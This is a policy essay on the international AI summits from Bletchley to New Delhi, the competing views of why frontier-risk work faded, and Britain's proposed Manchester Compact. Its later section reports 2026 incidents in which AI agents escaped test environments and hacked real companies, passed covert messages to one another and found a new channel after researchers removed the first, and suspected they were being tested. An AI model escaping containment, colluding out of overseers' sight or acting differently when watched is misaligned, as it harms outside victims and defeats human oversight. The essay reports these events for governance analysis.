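Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, so he considered a year between summits a large part of the time left to prepare. He wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts on its own. Amodei added on the podcast *Hard Fork* that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those in Paris would "look like fools" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2025).

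Amodei asked for more than a repeat of Bletchley. His first demand was that democracies lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using it to gain military dominance. A summit with that demand at the top of its agenda seems unlikely to have produced another common text with China.

On 6 February, days before leaders arrived for the summit, Yoshua Bengio presented the scientific report at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, and warned that the companies' race to build more powerful AI could have "harmful" effects, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). After the summit, he wrote on X that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them "much more seriously", and that they had missed the chance to do so.

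Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, criticised the text that governments were about to endorse after Transformer published a leaked draft. He called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, urged countries not to sign. *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) quotes the institute's head, MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who described the text as "appeasing words that lack substance" and a step backwards for international cooperation.

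In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, wrote that the organisers had not so much "deprioritised" discussions of risk as "excised" them. By his account, people who wanted to present new security threats or company safety frameworks did so in hastily booked hotels around the city, and the organisers put discussion of the scientific report in a back room. He did not want to fight for the next summit either, because he thought that trying to put extreme risks back on the programme in India, alongside growth, inclusion and everyday harms, would produce a weak text on all of them. He proposed that countries with technical expertise work on safety and security through separate channels. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "It's over" in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a blunter statement of the same conclusion.

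The best evidence for this view is a missed deadline. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. Transformer reported that the draft contained no thresholds and no plan for setting them later, and the final text has neither. This is stronger evidence than a change of title or tone, which can mean many things, because setting the thresholds was a specific task with a date.

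Critics who had wanted more attention to present-day harms were also dissatisfied. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms", and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that it offered no tools for holding companies to account. By these accounts, governments in Paris also did little about the everyday harms that Kamala Harris had raised in 2023.

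### Those who welcome it

Vance opened his speech to the leaders on 11 February by setting aside safety, the subject of the first summit. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, and added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, quotes the speech at length and welcomes it as a rejection of Europe's cautious approach to regulation.

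Vance said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly protect the companies already in the lead. He argued that when those companies request strict safety rules, officials should ask who benefits. He also attacked two EU laws, saying that the Digital Services Act forced American firms to censor speech and that the costs of the data protection law fell hardest on small companies. He said American AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and promised a "pro-worker" path in which AI would raise productivity and wages instead of replacing people.

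The French commission had made much the same point about incumbents, but its members worried that safety rules would entrench American companies, whereas Vance was defending American leadership in AI. In *Expert Comment*, an analysis from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argued that several of Vance's concerns support more regulation. They said that concern about dominant companies is a reason to enforce competition law against them, and that AI is unlikely to help workers without labour protections. They nevertheless welcomed the summit's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric, because they thought existential threats had taken up too much attention at Bletchley.

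Business leaders liked the new mood, and the company heads who had helped bring about the first summit were no longer asking for the same thing. The US Chamber of Commerce's Richards (2025) called Vance's remarks a "much-needed paradigm shift". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had argued for a British summit in 2023, told Axios that people were excited and that the energy was "very different" from Bletchley and Seoul.

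In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, welcomed the change for reasons that had little to do with Vance's. The title refers to Tegmark's complaint that the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". MacCarthy considers extinction a science-fiction fear that distracted governments from real dangers. Among these he includes large-scale cyberattacks, disinformation, bias, and help for amateurs who want to make chemical or biological weapons. He wants government institutes to keep testing models for these dangers. He was glad that loss of control had been dropped from the agenda, but he would keep most of the work on misuse. Vance's speech gave him little assurance that this work would continue, and he wondered whether the American institute would survive.

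The dates suggest that the change came from France rather than Vance, whose speech announced a shift that Macron's officials had already made. The newsletter Transformer found the final statement identical to its leaked draft, which was dated 30 January. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU governments approved the text on the evening of 6 February, five days before Vance spoke. The French had set their priorities by the previous summer, before the American election.

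### Two refusals

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final statement. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while Climate Action later counted 61 countries and the same two bodies. Macron had said that countries could still sign after the summit, which probably explains the difference. The Canadian list includes 22 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, among them China, which had not signed the Seoul texts. The six missing countries are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States.

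The British government said that it agreed with much of the text but objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The science minister, Vallance (2025), repeated this wording in a written answer on 26 February, *Artificial Intelligence*. In April, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), a member of the House of Lords asked which words the government had wanted removed, and Vallance offered to send her the details. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the wording in a letter to a different peer and again identified no passage. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what Britain disagreed with.

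Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. The day before the refusal, technology secretary Peter Kyle had called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer replied, "This isn’t about the US". Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain refused partly to align with the Americans and partly because it already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests, more kindly, that Britain was defending what it had started at Bletchley.

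Britain's security reason for refusing to sign is believable. It signed a separate agreement on cybersecurity in Paris and renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days later, so security clearly mattered to ministers. But if the government had wanted frontier risk in the text, it could have published the sentence it thought was missing, and it never did. Ministers may also have been motivated by relations with the Trump administration, for which the refusal was convenient.

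The American government gave no precise reason for rejecting the statement. CSIS reported that officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on no mention of existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. Vance's complaints about regulation and safety, often taken as the explanation, fit the text poorly, since the signatories committed themselves to almost no regulation and said very little about frontier risk. His speech is better evidence of the administration's general views on AI policy than of why it rejected this statement.

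Britain, then, objected mainly to omissions from the French text, while the United States objected mainly to its contents. Tegmark's claim that the weakness of the text "led countries not to sign" fits the British explanation but not the American one. A short statement about cyberattacks and weapons might have suited both governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly thought that rules confined to the most advanced models should bother Vance less than regulation across the whole economy. But if *The Times* was right, the Americans would have resisted any mention of extinction, so loss of control would have been much harder to include than misuse.

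Britain and the United States, which were behind the first framing and are home to most of the leading AI companies, both refused to endorse its replacement. That makes it harder to argue that Paris settled the matter. Yet the refusals hurt the Bletchley agenda more than the French programme did. A later host could restore a session on loss of control fairly easily, but would find it much harder to restore the partnership between the two countries that had given the subject its weight in 2023. The future of the summits was also in doubt, since some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more of them.

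### What carried on

Three things that happened around the summit count against the claim that Paris ended the safety agenda. The first is the scientific report. Bengio's team published it on 29 January to inform the summit's discussions, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Bengio attended side events all week, and CSIS noted that several of these dealt with loss of human control, the subject missing from the main programme. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford complained that the organisers had relegated the report to one of many side events and then ignored it. The week shows that researchers were still pursuing their agenda and could draw an audience, but it is weak evidence that governments were listening.

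France's own actions are harder to reconcile with a complete break from the safety agenda. On 31 January the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, by linking existing public bodies. France already belonged to the international network of safety institutes, and a December 2024 review of French AI policy on ActuIA treated that membership as proof that the country had an institute. China also used the summit to present its own counterpart to the Western institutes. Officials who believed the whole subject was hype would have had little reason to do any of this. The French seem to have regarded testing as useful technical work for specialists, while presidents concentrated on growth.

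The companies' conduct is the strongest point against the second view. In Seoul, 16 firms had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and CSIS found that many signatories had complied. Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and asked where the one from France's Mistral was. The Seoul deadline therefore still had some influence in Paris, even though the host had other priorities. But none of the companies presented its framework at the official event, where they preferred to show new products. The Paris statement only "noted" their commitments and set no date for the next round.

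## Third view: New Delhi corrected an agenda that was too narrow

Supporters of the third view doubt that governments agreed on a priority in 2023. Admirers of the Seoul summit and critics of the Paris one both assume such an agreement when they argue about whether later hosts kept to it. But few countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and even fewer signed the Seoul one. On this account, frontier risk was mainly the concern of a few rich governments, a few companies and some researchers. Later hosts invited more countries, which had other problems, and the agenda grew to include those problems. France began to broaden it. India went furthest and gave the fullest justification for doing so, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

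### The complaints of 2023

Critics called the first summit too narrow before it had begun. On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the main British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and Mozilla, published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The signatories called Bletchley a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, while the companies building the systems helped to shape the rules (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They worried about people who lose a job because of an algorithm, get an unfair loan assessment because of their postcode, or live under biometric surveillance.

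The signatories argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", which would make the two agendas stages of one project instead of rivals. This argument has some merit, because a regulator that can inspect a hiring tool and order a company to withdraw it has legal powers and staff that it could also use on a more dangerous system. But auditing loan software would not prepare a regulator to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so some of the work on frontier models would still have to start separately.

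Amba Kak, who runs the research group AI Now, was one of the few civil society representatives at Bletchley. On the second day, Kak told leaders and executives that the race to build larger models was making everyone more dependent on the few firms with the chips, cloud services and data (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). Kak also asked "safety for whom?" and welcomed independent testing, but wanted enforceable consequences when a test uncovered harm.

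Two Amnesty researchers wrote in the PoliticsHome article *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms* that Britain and the United States were trying to weaken the Council of Europe's AI treaty by leaving private companies out of its scope. If so, Britain had a poor case for leaving discrimination and similar harms to other forums, because it was making one of those forums less effective.

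These critics wanted binding rules, less power for a handful of companies, and a say for the people AI affects. None of them complained that the summit had done too little to spread the technology.

### India's case for a different subject

India's organisers also found the first agenda too narrow, but they started from what poorer countries stood to gain from AI. Two months before the summit, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025) that the government had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" and towards what AI could do for human development. He called AI the one real chance for many countries of the Global South to skip stages of development.

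Krishnan's interviewer cited a Pew survey from October 2025 in which 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19% of Indians. Krishnan attributed the difference to AI's threat to white-collar work, which makes up a much smaller share of jobs in India. The survey had no questions about pathogens or loss of control, so it cannot show that Indians think those risks are small. But it does suggest that a summit organised around concerns about AI would suit Americans better than Indians.

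Many of these countries worry mainly about being left out. Even the AI Now Institute, which distrusts most talk of AI for development, wrote in January 2026 that the prevailing feeling across much of the Global South was that countries would become more marginal if they failed to use and build AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account of the summit by participants from the Washington think tank, names three things that could exclude a country: economic barriers, regulation, and systems that do not fit its needs. For example, a country may be unable to afford the computing power, or its people may speak a language that the best models handle badly.

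These losses are already happening, and a government can do something about them. It can do far less about frontier models if no company in its country builds them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment says in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) that frontier development happens in the United States, "a little bit in China" and almost nowhere else, so nothing forces those two countries to listen to others. Leicht was explaining his pessimism about global coordination, but this is also a reason for a host with a hundred delegations to choose a subject on which most of them can act.

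Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, put the case most bluntly in a podcast interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). He said that existential risk is a fine topic for people who do not depend on AI for basic services. Where AI could bring better health care and schooling to a great many people, he argued, it made no sense to begin with a "0.0001 percent" risk of catastrophe.

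Ravindran gave no source for that number, and the international scientific report does not support such confidence. An AI-assisted epidemic would harm poorer countries too, and those with the weakest hospitals would probably suffer most. The development argument is a strong reason to add subjects to the Bletchley agenda but a weaker reason to remove frontier risk, unless leaders have too little time to cover both.

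### The summit of February 2026

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays for Carnegie India, the Endowment's New Delhi centre, is the most complete statement of the third view. It reports about 600,000 attendees, 22 heads of state or government and more than 300 exhibitors, though Brookings puts attendance at 300,000. Krishnan presented admitting the public as a deliberate effort to give ordinary people access to leading thinkers in AI.

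The large crowds had little to do with the diplomacy. The Brookings participants called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Perrigo reported that some delegates could not get to their own panels, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic addressed a hall that was more than half empty after the organisers restricted entry. China was almost absent because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, though its government endorsed the final text.

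The organisers divided the work among seven groups, called chakras. More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Each group produced at least one voluntary programme or text, and the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists them.

| Pillar | What came out of it |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources |
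| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of working AI projects for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests, tools and good practice, and a guidance note on governance |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge about adoption |
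| Human capital | Principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on resilient infrastructure |

The Global AI Impact Commons shows what India meant by impact. Many AI projects in poorer countries succeed as pilots but never expand, and officials in neighbouring countries do not hear of them. The Commons records what each project achieved and the money, staff, equipment and partners it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, which is used in Indian courtrooms. The system needs few resources and suits countries with a similar common-law tradition, and there are now pilots in Africa. Singh and colleagues think the collection will need permanent funding and regular checking to stay useful, and they would like it to include failed projects.

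India also obtained two promises from 13 AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the companies will:

- **Report on use.** They will publish statistics, based on anonymised and aggregated data, about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
- **Test in more languages.** They will help to build data sets and benchmarks for under-represented languages and cultures. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), they remain free to choose their tools and methods.

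Both promises address real gaps. A labour ministry deciding whom to retrain cannot see which tasks people are handing to AI, because only the companies have that information. A health chatbot that passes its tests in English may still give bad advice in Bengali. But unlike the companies' promises in Seoul, neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities. Perrigo noted that the commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on risk. Ravindran said the organisers had kept the commitments "lightweight", and that two unnamed companies still declined to sign.

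### The place left for safety

Ravindran rejects the common view that India dropped safety, and says that more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions dealt with it. The podcast's introduction describes these as events on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", and Ravindran's list in the interview begins with access, the subject that supposedly replaced safety. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much time anyone spent on misuse or loss of control.

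There is better evidence that safety stayed on the agenda. Brazil and Japan co-chaired a working group on safety, one of seven at the summit, and 22 countries supported its guidance note on AI governance. The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tests suited to places with little money or data. Yoshua Bengio presented the second scientific report in New Delhi. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session on international coordination on AI safety and how developing economies could shape it together.

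Little of this reached the texts that governments and companies endorsed. The declaration refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but does not contain the word "safety". In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". Safety in New Delhi was mostly left to specialists, much as in Paris, though India gave them a working group and rooms at the venue.

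### Why the United States signed this time

The United States had refused to endorse the Paris statement, and its position seemed little changed in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office and led the US delegation, told delegates on 20 February: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the summits' progress from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but suspected that the change might be little more than cosmetic. He complained that too many international forums still had an "atmosphere of fear".

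Kratsios made his own version of the argument from development, saying that policy focused on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy. He also reminded his hosts that Donald Trump had repealed the Biden administration's diffusion framework, a set of export rules that he said had put India in a second tier of partners. The example was shrewd because it let him present the previous administration's caution as a cause of the exclusion that many delegates feared.

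His remedy was for other countries to buy American technology. "Real AI sovereignty", he said, means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's own people, and no country can realistically build everything itself. He offered a National Champions Initiative to combine partner countries' AI firms with American technology, volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps to help with installation, and financing through several agencies and a World Bank fund. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) adds a standards programme for AI agents, run by CAISI, the renamed safety institute.

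A country that accepts this offer could keep sensitive data at home and adapt models to its own languages, but it would still depend on American firms and American export policy for its next chips. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch had a commercial interest in saying this, since Mistral sells an alternative to American models, but his argument is still valid. The Brookings participants agree with Kratsios that most countries can't be self-sufficient. In a report with a European think tank, they and their colleagues advise governments to list their dependencies and spread them among several suppliers, which is different from adopting one country's technology as a package.

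The New Delhi text suited this sales effort. Governments promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", praised the wide adoption of AI, repeatedly described the programmes as voluntary and created no regulator. Brookings infers that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement did not bind anyone either. The New Delhi declaration also has milder versions of the passages on cooperation, inclusion and the environment that had reportedly put off American officials in Paris. Kratsios had just called climate and equity "ideological" obsessions in his speech. Relations with India were probably the deciding factor. The two countries signed a bilateral declaration on AI the same day, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply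 chains. Endorsing India's main text required nothing of Washington, and refusing to do so that weekend would have soured both agreements.

### How many governments endorsed it

Reports of the number of endorsers vary from 86 to 94, mostly because some count only countries and the list grew after the summit. The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to gain more signatures, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). When it was published on 21 February, it had 88 endorsers. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) identifies these as 86 countries and two international organisations. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported.

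The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. One more country must have joined after 24 February. A table in the Carnegie India essays counts the two organisations twice, giving 92 countries plus the EU and the Fund.

On any of these counts, the New Delhi text has by far the most endorsers of any summit declaration in the series. Twelve African countries endorsed it, compared with three at Bletchley. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. So did 26 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. That overlap makes it harder to treat New Delhi as a vote against the first agenda. The same governments endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and a programme for spreading AI in 2026, and it is unclear from their signatures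 which they thought more important.

### An agenda approved by industry?

Kak, who had criticised Bletchley as a participant, also criticised New Delhi, telling AFP that wide support for the declaration, above all from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and not one that "meaningfully protects the public". Some evidence supports this criticism. The companies made modest promises while announcing large investments, and India's IT minister expected more than $200 billion in investment over two years. Nolan pointed out that governments called for fair access to AI without confronting the concentration of computing power and expertise in a few companies and countries.

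India's organisers can reply that no company took part in the safety working group, which consisted of countries and international organisations, according to Ravindran. Kak's inference would also mean that the Bletchley agenda had industry approval, since the United States endorsed that declaration too and the leading AI companies supported the summit. Kak and the other critics of 2023 would accept that conclusion, but it means that American support cannot be used to distinguish a good agenda from a bad one. Governments also sign vague texts for reasons unrelated to industry, such as courtesy to the host.

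AI Now's assessment after the summit was more favourable to the new subject than Kak's remark suggests. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) wrote that talk of superintelligence and existential risk centres the "delusions of billionaires", whereas "impact" centres people's needs, "though weakly" and "without the people themselves". They objected to companies and governments using words such as "sovereignty" to sell products, but thought the words were still worth reclaiming.

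Who was left out is a more serious problem for the third view than American approval. Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) complained that engagement with civil society was "woefully absent", and that the summits had proved largely irrelevant to binding protection of rights. Amnesty had documented an automated welfare system in the state of Telangana that shut thousands of people out of support with food, income and housing. India's Internet Freedom Foundation wrote that the summit "promises little more than spectacle", according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Amnesty had wanted binding safeguards in 2023 and was still asking for them in 2026. New Delhi broadened the agenda in the way governments hoping to adopt AI had wanted, but did much less for people already affected by its errors.

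### A text that nobody can break

Governments can also easily agree on a text that requires nothing of them. In most of the New Delhi declaration, they "recognize" an aim and "take note" of a voluntary programme. They set no targets for countries to meet before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The more specific documents drew less support, even though they are voluntary too. The declaration has 92 endorsers, while the charter on access to AI resources has 25 and the guidance note on governance has 22.

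Ravindran acknowledged this trade-off, saying that "almost none" of the countries that supported the guidance note would have done so if it had been prescriptive. Ravindran defended the choice by arguing that laws and needs differ too much for one policy to suit everyone, and that a list of issues is useful to a government writing its first AI policy. That is reasonable for a guidance note, but it does not explain the Trusted AI Commons' shortage of money, since a state can pay for a shared set of tests without giving up any control over its laws. Governments and other backers did not give the Commons enough for development work of its own, so it will begin by collecting what others have made.

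Defenders of New Delhi can fairly reply that the earlier summits did little better. The Bletchley Declaration imposed no duties either, and the ministers in Seoul missed their own deadline for risk thresholds. Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris text for neglecting catastrophic risk, told AFP that the New Delhi promises were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any commitments at all. He wanted governments to build on them until they became legally binding. But the Seoul ministers' failure was visible because they had written down what they meant to do and by when. New Delhi set no comparable goals or deadlines, so nobody will be able to point to a similar failure in Geneva.

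Ravindran's view of the priorities had shifted by June 2026. In the interview in which Singh and Ravindran defended the summit's approach, Ravindran said that frontier risks had changed in ways that would have seemed speculative a year earlier, and that the rules for managing them would have to keep up. Because the most capable models were concentrated in two countries, Ravindran thought India might have to raise the matter with other governments instead of companies.

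## Fourth view: dangerous capabilities, and not the first framing, decide the agenda

Ravindran's change of emphasis fits a fourth view, that governments take up frontier risk when AI systems alarm them and set it aside when they don't, and that it matters little who called the first meeting. Sunak convened the Bletchley summit after a spring of public warnings from the people building the most capable models. No catastrophe followed, so the hosts in Paris and New Delhi could turn to investment and access. In 2026 AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked real companies, and by the end of the year leaders in London, Washington and Beijing were again worried about the most capable models.

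Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues set out the theory in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which the London think tank Chatham House published in March 2026, before most of this happened. They argue that the United States and China dominate AI and cannot trust each other to limit its military uses, and that Washington has little reason to restrain an industry it leads. They conclude that global rules may become possible only "when the costs of inaction become too great". One of the crises they imagined was a model failure that showed people had less control than they thought. They also studied the institutions and coalitions that came out of past shocks, including the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

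This view can be tested. If dangerous capabilities decide the agenda, even governments that rejected Bletchley's framing should act soon after something goes wrong. If the framing kept safety on the agenda, the revival should be strongest in Britain and in the bodies founded around the first two summits.

### What alarmed governments in 2026

In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

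*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets for other developers. Eastern Eye reported that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal database, and that they found another way to communicate after researchers removed the first.

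The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own on 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with open internet access and with some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

These events were small compared with the extreme case Sunak described in 2023, because people noticed the agents and stopped them. But in 2023 agents often got stuck in loops and loss of control was only a forecast, whereas by August 2026 politicians could cite incidents with dates and victims.

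Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action to explain the Hugging Face attack and prevent others. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentarian asked ministers what rules existed for reporting such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In September, after AI researchers issued new warnings of catastrophe, the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD calling for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" (quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

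### Britain's turn, from September to November

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, told reporters on the eve of the UN General Assembly's September meeting that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham thought Britain could be an "honest broker" because of AISI's expertise and the country's relations with the EU, the United States and China. Burnham said he did not want to become a "doom-monger", but that recent warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, which supports the fourth view.

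On 22 September Burnham told the Assembly that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for developing frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the technical follow-up, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, on 12 October 2026. AISI said that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging during development. It proposed working with the companies on better practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

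AISI's directors gave Burnham a much starker account in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November and published by the government the next day. The letter was mainly about the use of AI to build AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside it, explains that AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge results. More capable AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces more capable AI. Researchers would call this cycle recursive self-improvement if all of it ran without people. AISI is uncertain how far or how fast this will go, and sees reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

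The letter's figures show how quickly companies have handed work to AI. The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates from the companies' internal data that this shift has roughly doubled the pace at which models improve.

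De Zoete and Burnikell also gave a bleak assessment of safety methods. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. Testing is getting harder too, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

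On misuse, they also reported that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months but by February was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models released since then have improved even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

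One of that month's attacks forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools. At the same hearing he announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 to sign at its November 2027 summit, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

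According to the Prime Minister's Office's announcement of the plan, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and open AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, which Faisal says is on 14 and 15 December in Miami. The government had set aside another £500 million in its Budget for a package that includes frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

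### How the Manchester Compact differs from the Bletchley agenda

Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails. Each has a precedent in what governments agreed in 2023, but most go further.

| Guardrail proposed in 2026 | Nearest equivalent at Bletchley | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Governments listed unintended problems of control among the risks | Human control is now the central principle, and it covers AI that builds AI |
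| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans | Developers would also report what has already gone wrong |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Some governments and companies agreed to test models before release | The checks would cover how a company behaves as well as what its model can do |
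| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Governments welcomed AI's benefits and warned of misuse | Very little |

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention AI systems that build their successors. Such systems make both of Sunak's dangers harder to manage. Faster research could bring forward the capabilities needed for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it would leave less time to test for them. Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes two months and a company produces a more capable model every four. If development doubles in speed, the next model is ready just as the evaluation of the last one ends. AISI adds that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation shapes the next more. A fault in one model's behaviour might then pass to its successor before anyone found it.

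Incident reporting responds directly to the events of July. Those agents attacked outsiders during internal testing, so a government test just before release would have come too late. Reporting also lets companies learn from each other's accidents. If one firm's agents find a way around its monitoring software, a competitor with a similar system can check for the same flaw only if someone tells it.

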